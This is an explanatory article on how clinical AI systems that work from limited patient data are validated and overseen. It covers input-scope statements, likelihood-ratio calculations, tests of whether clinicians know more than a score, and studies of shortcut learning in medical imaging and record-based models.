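# Validating and overseeing clinical AI systems that work from limited patient data

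## What a clinical AI system sees and what a clinician can see

Clinical AI systems are programs fitted to data from past patients. They take in data about a new patient and return a diagnosis, a risk estimate, a measurement or advice. Manufacturers sell them to flag suspected strokes on scans, find abnormal rhythms in heart tracings and warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Most work from far less information than a doctor or nurse at the bedside could gather. Validating such a system means establishing how often it is right, for which patients and on what question. Overseeing it means making sure people can notice and correct its errors once it is in use. Both are harder when the program never received the evidence that would change the answer, because its output may not show that anything was missing.

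In an invented example, a woman of 45 comes to an emergency department after three weeks of worsening breathlessness. A nurse records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and software analyses it for signs of heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. From the tracing alone, the software estimates a low probability of heart failure. The woman sleeps propped on three pillows because her breathing gets worse when she lies flat, and both her legs are swollen to the shin. A blood sample on its way to the laboratory will show whether she is anaemic and give her level of natriuretic peptide, a hormone that the heart releases when its walls stretch. Another hospital has an ultrasound scan of her heart from last year. A doctor with a telephone could gather most of this information in ten minutes, but the ECG software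 cannot use any of it, however well it performs on tracings.

An *input channel* is one kind of data that a system receives, such as an ECG, a chest X-ray, a set of laboratory values or a typed note. A system's *input scope* is the full set of channels, time periods and fields that it can use for one patient. Here it is one channel and ten seconds. *Missing evidence* is information about the patient that is relevant to the decision but that the system did not receive.

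*Decoding AI for transplantation* (Aubert, Cortes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in kidney medicine. When a transplant patient has a raised creatinine (a blood marker of poor kidney function), a doctor takes a few minutes to combine the creatinine trend, the protein in the urine, last year's antibodies against the donor organ and the latest biopsy. Most AI tools in the field take one of these kinds of data and answer one question about it.

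### The main kinds of system

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of brightness values. A neural network, a series of adjustable calculations fitted to labelled examples, turns the grid into a score, and a threshold chosen in advance turns the score into a flag. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) found several image classifiers among the products on sale for intensive care. Some check whether a breathing tube is at the right depth on a chest X-ray, and one marks areas on a lung ultrasound that suggest fluid or airless tissue.

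Waveform models do the same with a signal that varies over time. A standard twelve-lead ECG sampled 500 times a second for ten seconds produces 60,000 numbers, but none of them describe other things a clinician could examine, such as the patient's legs. The products that Freyer and colleagues list include twelve-lead software for common heart abnormalities and a program that checks a single lead for signs that the patient's circulation is becoming unstable.

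Risk scores computed from the health record use selected fields, such as vital signs and laboratory results. One product, eCART, warns that an adult on an ordinary ward may be deteriorating, and another, Sepsis ImmunoScore, estimates the risk of sepsis within 24 hours. These scores use more information about the patient than a tracing provides, but they are limited to the fields the developers picked and what staff entered in them. If a nurse records the three pillows at all, that detail goes into a free-text note, which a score built on numeric fields cannot use.

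A text-only language model, trained on very large amounts of writing to continue a passage, works from whatever somebody types. In principle, that could include how many pillows the patient sleeps on, how their legs look, their blood results and the conclusion of last year's scan. But the model receives only descriptions of these things. "ECG normal" in a typed note is somebody's reading of the tracing, and the model can't check it against the tracing itself. The review by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adds that fluent output can leave out critical alternatives or convey more certainty than the evidence allows.

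Multimodal AI models that take both text and images can receive the X-ray or a picture of the tracing as well as the note, but somebody still has to supply both. Other tools also combine sources. Aubert and colleagues point to the iBox, a score that uses clinical, tissue and immunological data to predict how long a transplanted kidney will last.

### Four ways evidence goes missing

The remedy for missing evidence depends on why it is missing. The ECG software can't account for the woman's swollen legs because its designers gave it no input for them, so careful examination and good record-keeping will not change its output. The swelling can inform the decision only through a different product or a person who looks at her legs and weighs them alongside the output.

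A record-based score may well have a field for her blood result, but the laboratory has not reported it yet. The software must then refuse to answer, insert a typical value, carry forward an old one, or treat the absence itself as a clue. Aubert and colleagues give two examples from transplant care, a visit without a biopsy and a pending antibody result, and warn that a model trained on complete data can behave unpredictably when such results are missing. The person at the screen may see the usual kind of number and be unable to tell that the software used a typical value instead of the patient's own.

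A system can also receive evidence that has no effect on its output. Suppose a text-and-image model receives the tracing together with a long referral letter, and the letter's third page gives the result of last year's scan. The model's answer may be exactly the same as it would have been without that page. The manufacturer's list of inputs shows only what the system accepts, so someone has to alter or remove the scan result and check whether the output changes.

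Other information was never collected. The woman had chemotherapy for lymphoma at nineteen, with a drug that can weaken the heart muscle years later. Her hospital record begins when she was thirty, and nobody in the emergency department has asked about earlier treatment. No program connected to that record can recover this fact, and the doctor can't learn it either until someone asks the woman.

These categories describe how an item relates to a particular system, so one item can fall under several of them. The ECG software has no channel for last year's scan. A model that accepts scan reports has a channel for it, but the channel is empty because the report is in another hospital's archive. If a clerk obtains the report and the model's answer doesn't take it into account, the scan becomes evidence present but unused.

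### How accuracy is measured

Researchers test how well the ECG software answers its own question by comparing its answers with a *reference standard*, the method a study uses to decide what each patient really had. For heart failure, that might be an ultrasound scan of the heart and a cardiologist's diagnosis. The counts below are for an invented group of 1,000 breathless patients, 100 of whom have heart failure.

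| | Heart failure | No heart failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the patient | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Software does not flag the patient | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The likelihood ratio of a result is how often it occurs among patients with the disease divided by how often it occurs among patients without it, which is 8 for a flag (80% over 10%) and about 0.22 for no flag (20% over 90%). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than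 a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates of disease. If the software is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk will turn out to have the disease. AUROC and calibration cannot be calculated from this table because they require the scores behind the flags.

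Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had heart failure, the system would produce 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall from 47% to about 7%. Lowering the threshold would catch more patients with heart failure but also flag more without it. Baydili and colleagues say a system's clinical value depends on prevalence, threshold and calibration, among other things, and an AUROC reported alone gives none of these.

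All of these are also group averages. The 20 patients the software missed may differ from the 80 it caught in ways that examining their legs would have shown. Whether the findings from her legs and the scan should change the decision for this woman is a separate calculation, which depends mostly on the likelihood ratio.

### How common narrow inputs are

The best public source is the list of AI-enabled devices kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 entries in the version updated on 4 September 2026, the most recent of which was authorized in June. New versions of a product appear as separate entries, and merging them leaves roughly 1,195 devices. Radiology was the lead review panel for 76.2%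 of entries and cardiovascular medicine for 9.5%.

A review panel is only a rough guide to what goes into a device, and the list has no field for inputs. Using the available fields, *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* could identify the type of scan for only 629 of 1,094 radiology devices. In 2025, Singh and colleagues went through the FDA's product codes and public summaries and assigned each device a core input. Freyer and colleagues report that Singh's team found images to be the core input for 84.4% of devices, physiological signals for 14.5%, molecular data for 0.7%, and health-record or other tabular data for 0.4%. Carey gives the counts behind those percentages in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*: 1,016 authorizations covering 736 distinct devices, three of which worked from records.

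That is strong evidence that authorized devices mostly centre on one kind of data, but weaker evidence that they diagnose from that data alone. A device classified by its "core input" may also use secondary ones, so a program that takes a scan and the patient's age would still count under images. Many of the listed devices also do not diagnose anything. Alshahrani found that 399 of the 1,614, about a quarter, fell under codes for scanners and other imaging equipment, where the AI typically sharpens the picture, positions the patient or takes a measurement. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted devices by function instead and put 28.0% of 1,357 FDA listings under decision support and prediction. That is compatible with most devices centring on one kind of data, since a prediction can come from a single ECG lead.

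The 0.4% figure for record-based devices is the one most likely to mislead a hospital, because hospitals may use many more record-based scores than the FDA's list suggests, and the list cannot show how many. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, for example software that gives recommendations to a professional who can review the basis for them. Freyer and colleagues add that tools a hospital builds and uses only in-house need no authorization in the United States or Europe. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page also warns that the list is not comprehensive, because staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The types of data that products use also vary by setting. Among the 36 intensive-care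 products that Freyer and colleagues identified in the United States and Europe, 15 relied mainly on physiological signals, nine on health records and nine on images.

Language models barely appear on the FDA's list. On 10 June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device using generative AI, which produces text or images. Fifteen days later UpDoc (2026), a company that sells software for managing patients between visits, announced in its own press release that the FDA had cleared what it called the first medical-device software with patient-facing language models. But after the FDA opened a consultation on generative AI in August, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way. Even if UpDoc is right, the FDA's list is almost no guide to how clinicians use typed-text systems.

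### The case for a narrow system

Some clinical questions need only one channel of data. An X-ray can show, almost by itself, whether a breathing tube has gone too far down the windpipe, and the patient's history would not change the answer. To validate a system for this task, researchers can collect a few thousand films, ask radiologists to measure the tube's position, fill in a table like the one above and repeat the exercise at another hospital. A system that judges why a patient is breathless is much harder to validate. The possible causes range from anaemia to a clot in the lung, and no single test can confirm or rule out all of them. A system with five optional channels can also receive them in 31 different combinations, and its performance might differ with each. Aubert and colleagues favour combining sources but accept that adding more makes it harder to see why a model reached its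 conclusion. They would hold such a tool to a higher standard because its failures are harder to notice.

Comparing an AI system with a clinician at the bedside can also overstate what the clinician sees. A hurried doctor may not lift the blanket to look at the legs, or know that last year's scan exists. No one can take in 60,000 voltage readings by eye, whereas deep neural networks can learn from patterns spread across images and signals. Baydili and colleagues describe this kind of learning as what these networks changed most. Aubert and colleagues write that no current tool takes in the whole patient, "but then neither does the clinician alone". Their worry about narrow tools is that people easily mistake a confident narrow answer for a complete one. For example, a low probability of heart failure from the tracing can turn into "heart failure excluded" by the time the woman reaches the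 ward.

The argument from measurement is weakened because developers often have not done the measuring that a narrow question makes possible. About 96% of the entries on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route, under which a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Alshahrani cites a count by Windecker and colleagues that found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. There is much less evidence that the devices benefit patients. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* summarizes an August 2026 analysis of 1,357 authorized devices. The analysis could link only 34 to registered prospective trials and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

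## Finding out whether the missing evidence would change the decision

A ten-second ECG tracing leaves out almost everything about a patient, but most of the missing information would not change the decision. A hospital considering the ECG software has to identify the few missing items that would change it.

### Writing an input-scope statement

An input-scope statement is about a page long and lists the channels a system reads, the period they cover, the fields it uses within each channel, the evidence it excludes and who holds that evidence. The statement for the ECG software begins with its only channel, the twelve-lead tracing. The software reads only the ten seconds just recorded, so it cannot compare today's tracing with last year's. It uses only the voltages, not even the patient's age.

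The exclusions take more work to find. One way is to ask emergency doctors and cardiologists what would make them order a heart scan despite a reassuring tracing. For the breathless 45-year-old woman, they might give these answers.

| Excluded evidence | Who holds it | How to get it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness when lying flat | The patient | Ask her |
| Swollen legs | Nobody, until someone examines her | Lift the blanket |
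| Natriuretic peptide | The laboratory | Wait for the result |
| Last year's heart scan | Another hospital | Telephone for the report |
| Chemotherapy at nineteen | The patient, perhaps a cancer centre | Ask about earlier treatment |

A system that reads record fields needs the same treatment, and its gaps are easier to overlook because the list of fields looks thorough. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) discusses the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which emergency doctors use to judge how dangerous a bleed in the gut is. The score has nine inputs: two blood results (urea nitrogen and haemoglobin), blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease, black stools or a history of fainting with the bleed. It has no field for blood thinners, although they make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's electronic record may not mention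 them either, particularly if she has seldom seen a doctor before. In that case only she knows whether she takes them, and the statement should include this.

### The calculation for one patient

An excluded item matters if knowing it could move a patient's estimated risk across the threshold at which doctors would act. Suppose a hospital sends breathless patients for a heart ultrasound when their risk of heart failure is 5% or more. The hospital is then accepting up to 19 normal scans for every case found.

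The calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Before any test, the woman's risk is 10%, as in the invented group of 1,000 patients, so her odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. The software does not flag her. That result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, rounded down slightly, and multiplying her odds by it gives 0.022, a risk of about 2.2%. Based on the tracing alone, she goes home without a scan. But if her legs are swollen, and that finding has a likelihood ratio of 5, multiplying again returns her odds to 0.111 and her risk to 10%, twice the level at which the hospital refers patients.

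Working backwards from the threshold is often more useful because it shows how strong a missing finding would have to be. The 5% threshold is equivalent to odds of 0.053. Dividing that by 0.022, the odds for a patient the software did not flag, gives 2.4, so any unseen finding with a likelihood ratio above about 2.4 would reverse the decision for that patient. Flagged patients have a risk of about 47%. Only a finding with a likelihood ratio below 0.06 would bring that under 5%, and few bedside findings are that reassuring. For this software and this threshold, then, the hospital should focus on missing findings in unflagged patients.

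The figure of 0.2 is invented but not far from real performance. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review, describes a 2019 model by Attia and colleagues that looks for a weak left ventricle, one that pumps out 35% or less of its blood with each beat. Its sensitivity was 86.3% and its specificity 85.7%, which works out at a likelihood ratio of 0.16 for a negative result. With that ratio the woman's risk falls to 1.7%, and the swollen legs raise it to about 8%, still over the threshold. (Heart failure also occurs in patients whose left ventricle pumps normally, so a model built to find weak pumping would probably be less reassuring about heart failure as a whole.)

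### When the two results are not independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the two results are independent given disease status. Among patients with heart failure, those with swollen legs must be just as likely to be flagged as those without, and the same must hold among patients who do not have heart failure. This assumption often fails in medicine because severe disease tends to produce several signs at once.

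Invented counts show how much can go wrong. Suppose the software misses 18 of the 100 patients with heart failure and correctly leaves 810 of the other 900 unflagged, which makes the ratio exactly 0.2. Leg swelling occurs in 50 of the 100 and 90 of the 900, so its overall likelihood ratio is 5. The rows below differ only in how many of the 18 missed patients have swollen legs.

| Which patients the software misses | Missed patients with swelling | Unflagged patients with swelling but no heart failure | Risk for an unflagged patient with swelling |
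|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 9 of 18 | 81 of 810 | 10% |
| Mostly mild cases, which rarely cause swelling | 2 of 18 | 81 of 810 | 2.4% |
| Mostly a type that often causes swelling | 15 of 18 | 81 of 810 | 15.6% |

If the software misses mostly mild cases, the swelling adds almost nothing to the woman's risk and she stays below the threshold. If it misses a type of heart failure that leaves the tracing nearly normal but fills the legs with fluid, the simple multiplication understates her risk by a third. A textbook likelihood ratio for swollen legs, taken from breathless patients in general, is 5 in every row, so the hospital cannot use it to work out which row applies. To do that, the hospital needs to know how well swelling separates sick from healthy patients among those the software did not flag.

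The same caution applies when two findings are missing. Needing three pillows to sleep and having swollen legs can both come from the same excess fluid, so multiplying their likelihood ratios together would probably count that fluid twice.

### A test for whether the missing evidence matters

Statisticians would frame the hospital's question as whether the outcome Y is conditionally independent of some other piece of evidence Z, given the system's inputs X. If Z still helps to predict Y among patients with the same X, no system restricted to X can predict their outcomes as well as the best system that also uses Z.

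Often nobody wrote Z down. The doctor may have noticed the patient's colour or heard something in her story, but the record contains only the decision. Alur and colleagues therefore use the doctor's decision as a stand-in for whatever the doctor knew. If doctors have no useful information beyond X, then among patients with identical inputs, the doctors' decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes.

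1. For each past patient, collect the system's inputs, the doctor's decision and what later happened.
2. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
3. Count the doctors' errors across all the pairs.
4. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Count the errors again. Repeat the whole shuffle many times.
5. Work out how often a shuffled set has as few errors as the real one. That proportion is, near enough, the p-value, the chance of the doctors doing so well if they knew nothing beyond X.

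They tested it on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one American health system with gut bleeding between 2014 and 2018. X consisted of the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford score. The decision was whether the emergency doctor admitted the patient. The outcome counted as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

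The doctors looked poor on accuracy alone. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients had a bad outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, with nearly the same sensitivity (98%, against the doctors' 99%). A manager who saw only these figures might conclude that the score could replace the doctors' judgement.

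The paired comparison suggested the opposite. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. In the other 956, a swap made no difference because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. So in the 44 pairs where the doctors admitted only one patient and only one did badly, they correctly admitted the patient who did badly 42 times. Coin flips would do as well less than once in ten billion attempts. The published p-value is given only as below 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 shuffles can give. With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so a small hospital could easily miss a real effect with this test.

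A doctor can be less accurate than a score and still have information that the score lacks. Alur and colleagues show this with a toy model in which the outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus noise. The algorithm has only X but uses it precisely. The expert sees both but notes only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise of her own. She can easily be less accurate than the algorithm, yet her answer still contains information about U that the algorithm could never recover from X. Comparing the accuracy of doctors and software, though common, therefore cannot show whether missing evidence matters.

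The test behind the bleeding result doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes. Only a patient in hospital can receive the urgent treatment that counts as a bad outcome, so admitting someone could make the doctor look right. Alur and colleagues reply that a gut specialist usually decides on that treatment, and that they counted discharged patients who came back. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The test also doesn't identify what the doctors knew, which may have been the blood thinners or something else.

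The hospital can't match patients on their ECGs, because no two patients share the same 60,000 numbers. It can instead pair patients who received the same score from the software. The test then shows whether doctors add anything to that score, which is a narrower question than whether they add anything to the tracing. Where staff did record the missing item, analysts can also predict outcomes with and without it for patients not used to fit the model, and count how many cross the referral threshold when it is included.

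### What clinical history does for people who read images

Radiologists have run a simpler experiment since the 1960s. The same readers interpret the same images twice, once with the patient's history and once without. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, found 16 articles reporting such experiments. History improved accuracy overall and never reduced it significantly, but the gain was smaller with patients' actual histories than with invented ones.

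*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviews 20 studies of middling quality. In a 1992 experiment with 109 X-ray examinations and eight readers, history raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.84. A drawing of where the foot hurt raised sensitivity for subtle fractures from 67% to 73%, with no loss of specificity. The largest gain, from 38% to 84% sensitivity on chest X-rays, came from only seven cases and from histories that hinted at the abnormality. Two studies found no gain, one of them with 247 chest X-rays.

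The type of scan also mattered. Sensitivity for stroke on CT was 52% when the request mentioned stroke and 38% when it did not. On MRI, it was about 95% either way. The comparison is loose because these were different patients, but it is consistent with the argument for narrow systems.

History can also mislead. In the seven-case study, the history had suggested all nine false positives. In a study of CT reports, three of the five reports based on incorrect request details became less accurate once the readers saw those details. Radiologists reading borderline chest films of children reported more signs of bronchiolitis, a lung infection, when the history suggested it, and their false positives rose. A later review by Yapp and colleagues, summarized in Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, counted 15 studies in which diagnostic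 performance improved with the history, six with no significant change and one with a decline.

Even the improvements may overstate the benefit to patients. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) compared radiologists' readings of breast ultrasounds with and without the earlier mammogram. The AUROC was 4.6% higher with the mammogram. But the treating doctor has the mammogram result anyway, so it is fairer to combine that result with each ultrasound reading before comparing them. The difference was then much smaller. Some of the apparent gain came from mammogram information passed on through the ultrasound report, and a doctor who weighs both results may count that information twice. The same could happen with software that uses the patient's history.

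### A case where the tracing held the decisive clue

Limited patient data sometimes contains what everyone else missed. In June 2026 Hartman and colleagues published one such case in *Nature Medicine*. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*, a 45-year-old man came to the emergency department with four days of worsening breathlessness and a productive cough after exposure to wildfire smoke. His pulse was fast, his chest X-ray was normal and a blood marker of heart injury was mildly raised. Doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home.

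As part of a trial, the hospital was running ECGs through EchoNext, a program that looks for structural heart disease, and it rated the patient high risk. According to *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, the team called him back a week later and found his heart pumping out just 10% of its blood with each beat. He had a rare genetic disorder and eventually received a transplant.

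In *AI will beat your doctor but a NYTimes story and NatMed paper*, the physician Vinay Prasad objected that breathlessness, an abnormal ECG and a raised heart marker already called for a full cardiac work-up, including an ultrasound scan. He also suspects, without offering evidence, that the clinical note is dishonest about the examination and that the man may have had signs such as swollen legs. Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, partly agreed with his main point. She told the newspaper that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have ordered the scan, but that doctors in a busy emergency room could easily overlook the need for it. Pierre Elias, who led EchoNext's development, replied that many ECGs are abnormal and that scanning every such patient would "probably bankrupt healthcare".

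They disagree about the man's risk before the software ran. If the ordinary evidence put it at 1%, a flag with the invented likelihood ratio of 8 raised it to about 7.5%, above the 5% threshold, and so provided the reason for a scan. If the ordinary evidence already put it at 10%, he was due a scan anyway, and the flag made up for a failure to act on facts in his chart. Prasad's reading seems stronger for this patient, given the raised marker, but a hospital where doctors overlook such facts could still benefit from the flag.

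One case cannot show how often that happens. NewYork-Presbyterian reports running EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had a heart ultrasound. EchoNext rated about 9% as high risk, roughly half of those had a scan, and nearly three-quarters of the scans found structural disease, about double the usual yield. But the hospital has a financial stake in Elias's company, and the patients who got scans may have looked sicker than those who didn't. A better check would reverse the bleeding study by matching patients on their symptoms, blood marker and routine ECG reading, scanning them all, and seeing whether EchoNext's score still separates those with heart disease from those without.

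## Checking what the model uses in place of the evidence it lacks

Software that lacks the decisive evidence still returns an answer, based on whatever in its inputs tended to accompany the disease in past patients. That can include the effects of treatment as well as signs of the disease. Suppose developers trained ECG software to detect heart failure using tracings from patients who already had the diagnosis. Some of those patients would have been taking digoxin, a heart drug that alters the shape of the tracing. Software that relied on the drug's effect would do well on similar patients but could miss heart failure in a breathless woman who has not been diagnosed or treated.

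The drug's effect on the tracing would be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A model can also make errors with a genuine risk factor if the data leave out the treatment that changed the patients' outcomes.

### How asthma came to look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. But another method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

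The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general. These invented counts for 10,000 patients reproduce the reversal.

| Care received | Patients with asthma | Deaths | Patients without asthma | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 900 | 45 (5%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
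| Ordinary care | 100 | 20 (20%) | 8,100 | 972 (12%) |
| All | 1,000 | 65 (6.5%) | 9,000 | 1,008 (11.2%) |

Patients with asthma die more often than others under either kind of care. They die less often overall because 90% of them receive intensive care, compared with 10% of the others. A model with no field for the care received can learn only the overall death rates in the bottom row. It would estimate a 6.5% risk of death for a patient with asthma, which would support sending her home, although her risk without intensive care is 20% or more.

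Adding a field for intensive care would not fix this, because the software has to give its estimate before anyone decides on the care. Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the estimate is used. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract on the same work, calls it "not necessarily right or wrong". A hospital forecasting deaths under its current practice could use the 6.5%, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone could not.

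The project's researchers could have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without the asthma field. They rejected it because they could not see what else it had learned. It might also have recommended sending pregnant women with pneumonia home, if they too had received prompt treatment. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them correct the weight by hand.

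Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to data from 14,199 of the project's patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, and doctors can read and redraw every curve. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on this task. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason.

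Deleting the asthma curve is easy but doesn't produce the right risk estimate. In the invented counts, it would give patients with asthma the average risk of 10.7%, only about half of what they face without intensive care. Other inputs, such as wheezing, might also bring back part of the asthma effect. Somebody has to supply the correct figure from clinical knowledge or from patients who did not get that care.

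### What a test order gives away

A model's inputs can also reflect doctors' decisions. In the pneumonia data, a patient's blood urea nitrogen was recorded as zero when nobody had measured it or staff assumed it was normal, and a zero lowered the model's risk estimate. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors seldom order the test for patients who look healthy, so the zero would partly reflect a doctor's impression of the patient.

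Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how common this is. They studied what predicted three-year survival among all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year, 2005 to 2006. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests (86%), having an order for the test was associated with survival, whatever the result. They compared the timing of the order with the result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

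Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived less often (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the difference.

Agniel and colleagues argue that a model can make good use of such signals if its developers account for them explicitly. That seems right for a research forecast, but the signals are less useful in a tool meant to inform the doctor. A sepsis alert that responds mainly to the doctor's order for blood cultures can score well in a study and still give the doctor no new information. It can also fail abruptly if the hospital starts running the test on everyone at admission, because the order no longer indicates suspicion and the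 software cannot detect the change.

The amount of data in a record is also related to how sick the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of a standard physical health scale had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest. Developers who include only patients with plenty of data will therefore train their models on an unusually sick group.

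### Shortcuts in medical images

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for those cases and 0.77 for the rest, so the model was worse at finding untreated patients, who are at greater risk.

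Ink causes a similar problem in skin clinics, because doctors often mark a suspicious mole before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested melanoma software, approved for sale in Europe, on 130 moles, including 23 melanomas. The researchers photographed each mole with and without violet surgical ink, then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

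| Picture | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 benign moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

The software raised more than three times as many false alarms on the same moles when the surrounding skin had been drawn on. Cropping the images led to even fewer false alarms than leaving the skin unmarked, which suggests that other things around the mole were also causing them.

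A model can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut to a diagnosis. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained pneumonia models on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used X-rays from Indiana as an outside test. The three sources provided 158,323 images in total. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A model trained on both reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. When tested on Mount Sinai and the NIH separately, it scored 0.805 and 0.733, both lower than its score on the two combined.

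A model can raise its AUROC by recognizing which hospital an image came from, because AUROC measures how often the model scores a sick patient above a healthy one. Based on the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, roughly three-quarters of the sick-healthy pairs in the combined test set pair a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. Recognizing the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. A network trained only to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two places. It sometimes relied on the metal token that marks the patient's left or right side, but most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

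Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut by changing how much the pneumonia rate differed between the two hospitals. A stronger shortcut made the model look better in internal testing but perform worse at Indiana. When the rate was 5% in both hospitals' data, the AUROC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 at Indiana.

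The early COVID-19 X-ray models came close to the worst case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt them using the developers' approach, with positive images from journal figures and websites and negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly in the training data. The models lost half their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain.

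### How to look for a shortcut

A hospital can begin by breaking down the results it already has by subgroup. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, did this for a hip fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, sorting the fractures by type and visibility. Sensitivity was 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for those in the neck of the thigh bone. This method requires somebody to think of each subgroup and label it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call unlabelled subgroups hidden stratification.

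Comparing a model's performance across the subgroups a hospital records can suggest the wrong cause for a gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection. The gap was significant with the natural distribution of chest drains but not when drains were balanced between the sexes, so much of the apparent sex difference came from the drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) guards against a related mistake by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings before comparing them.

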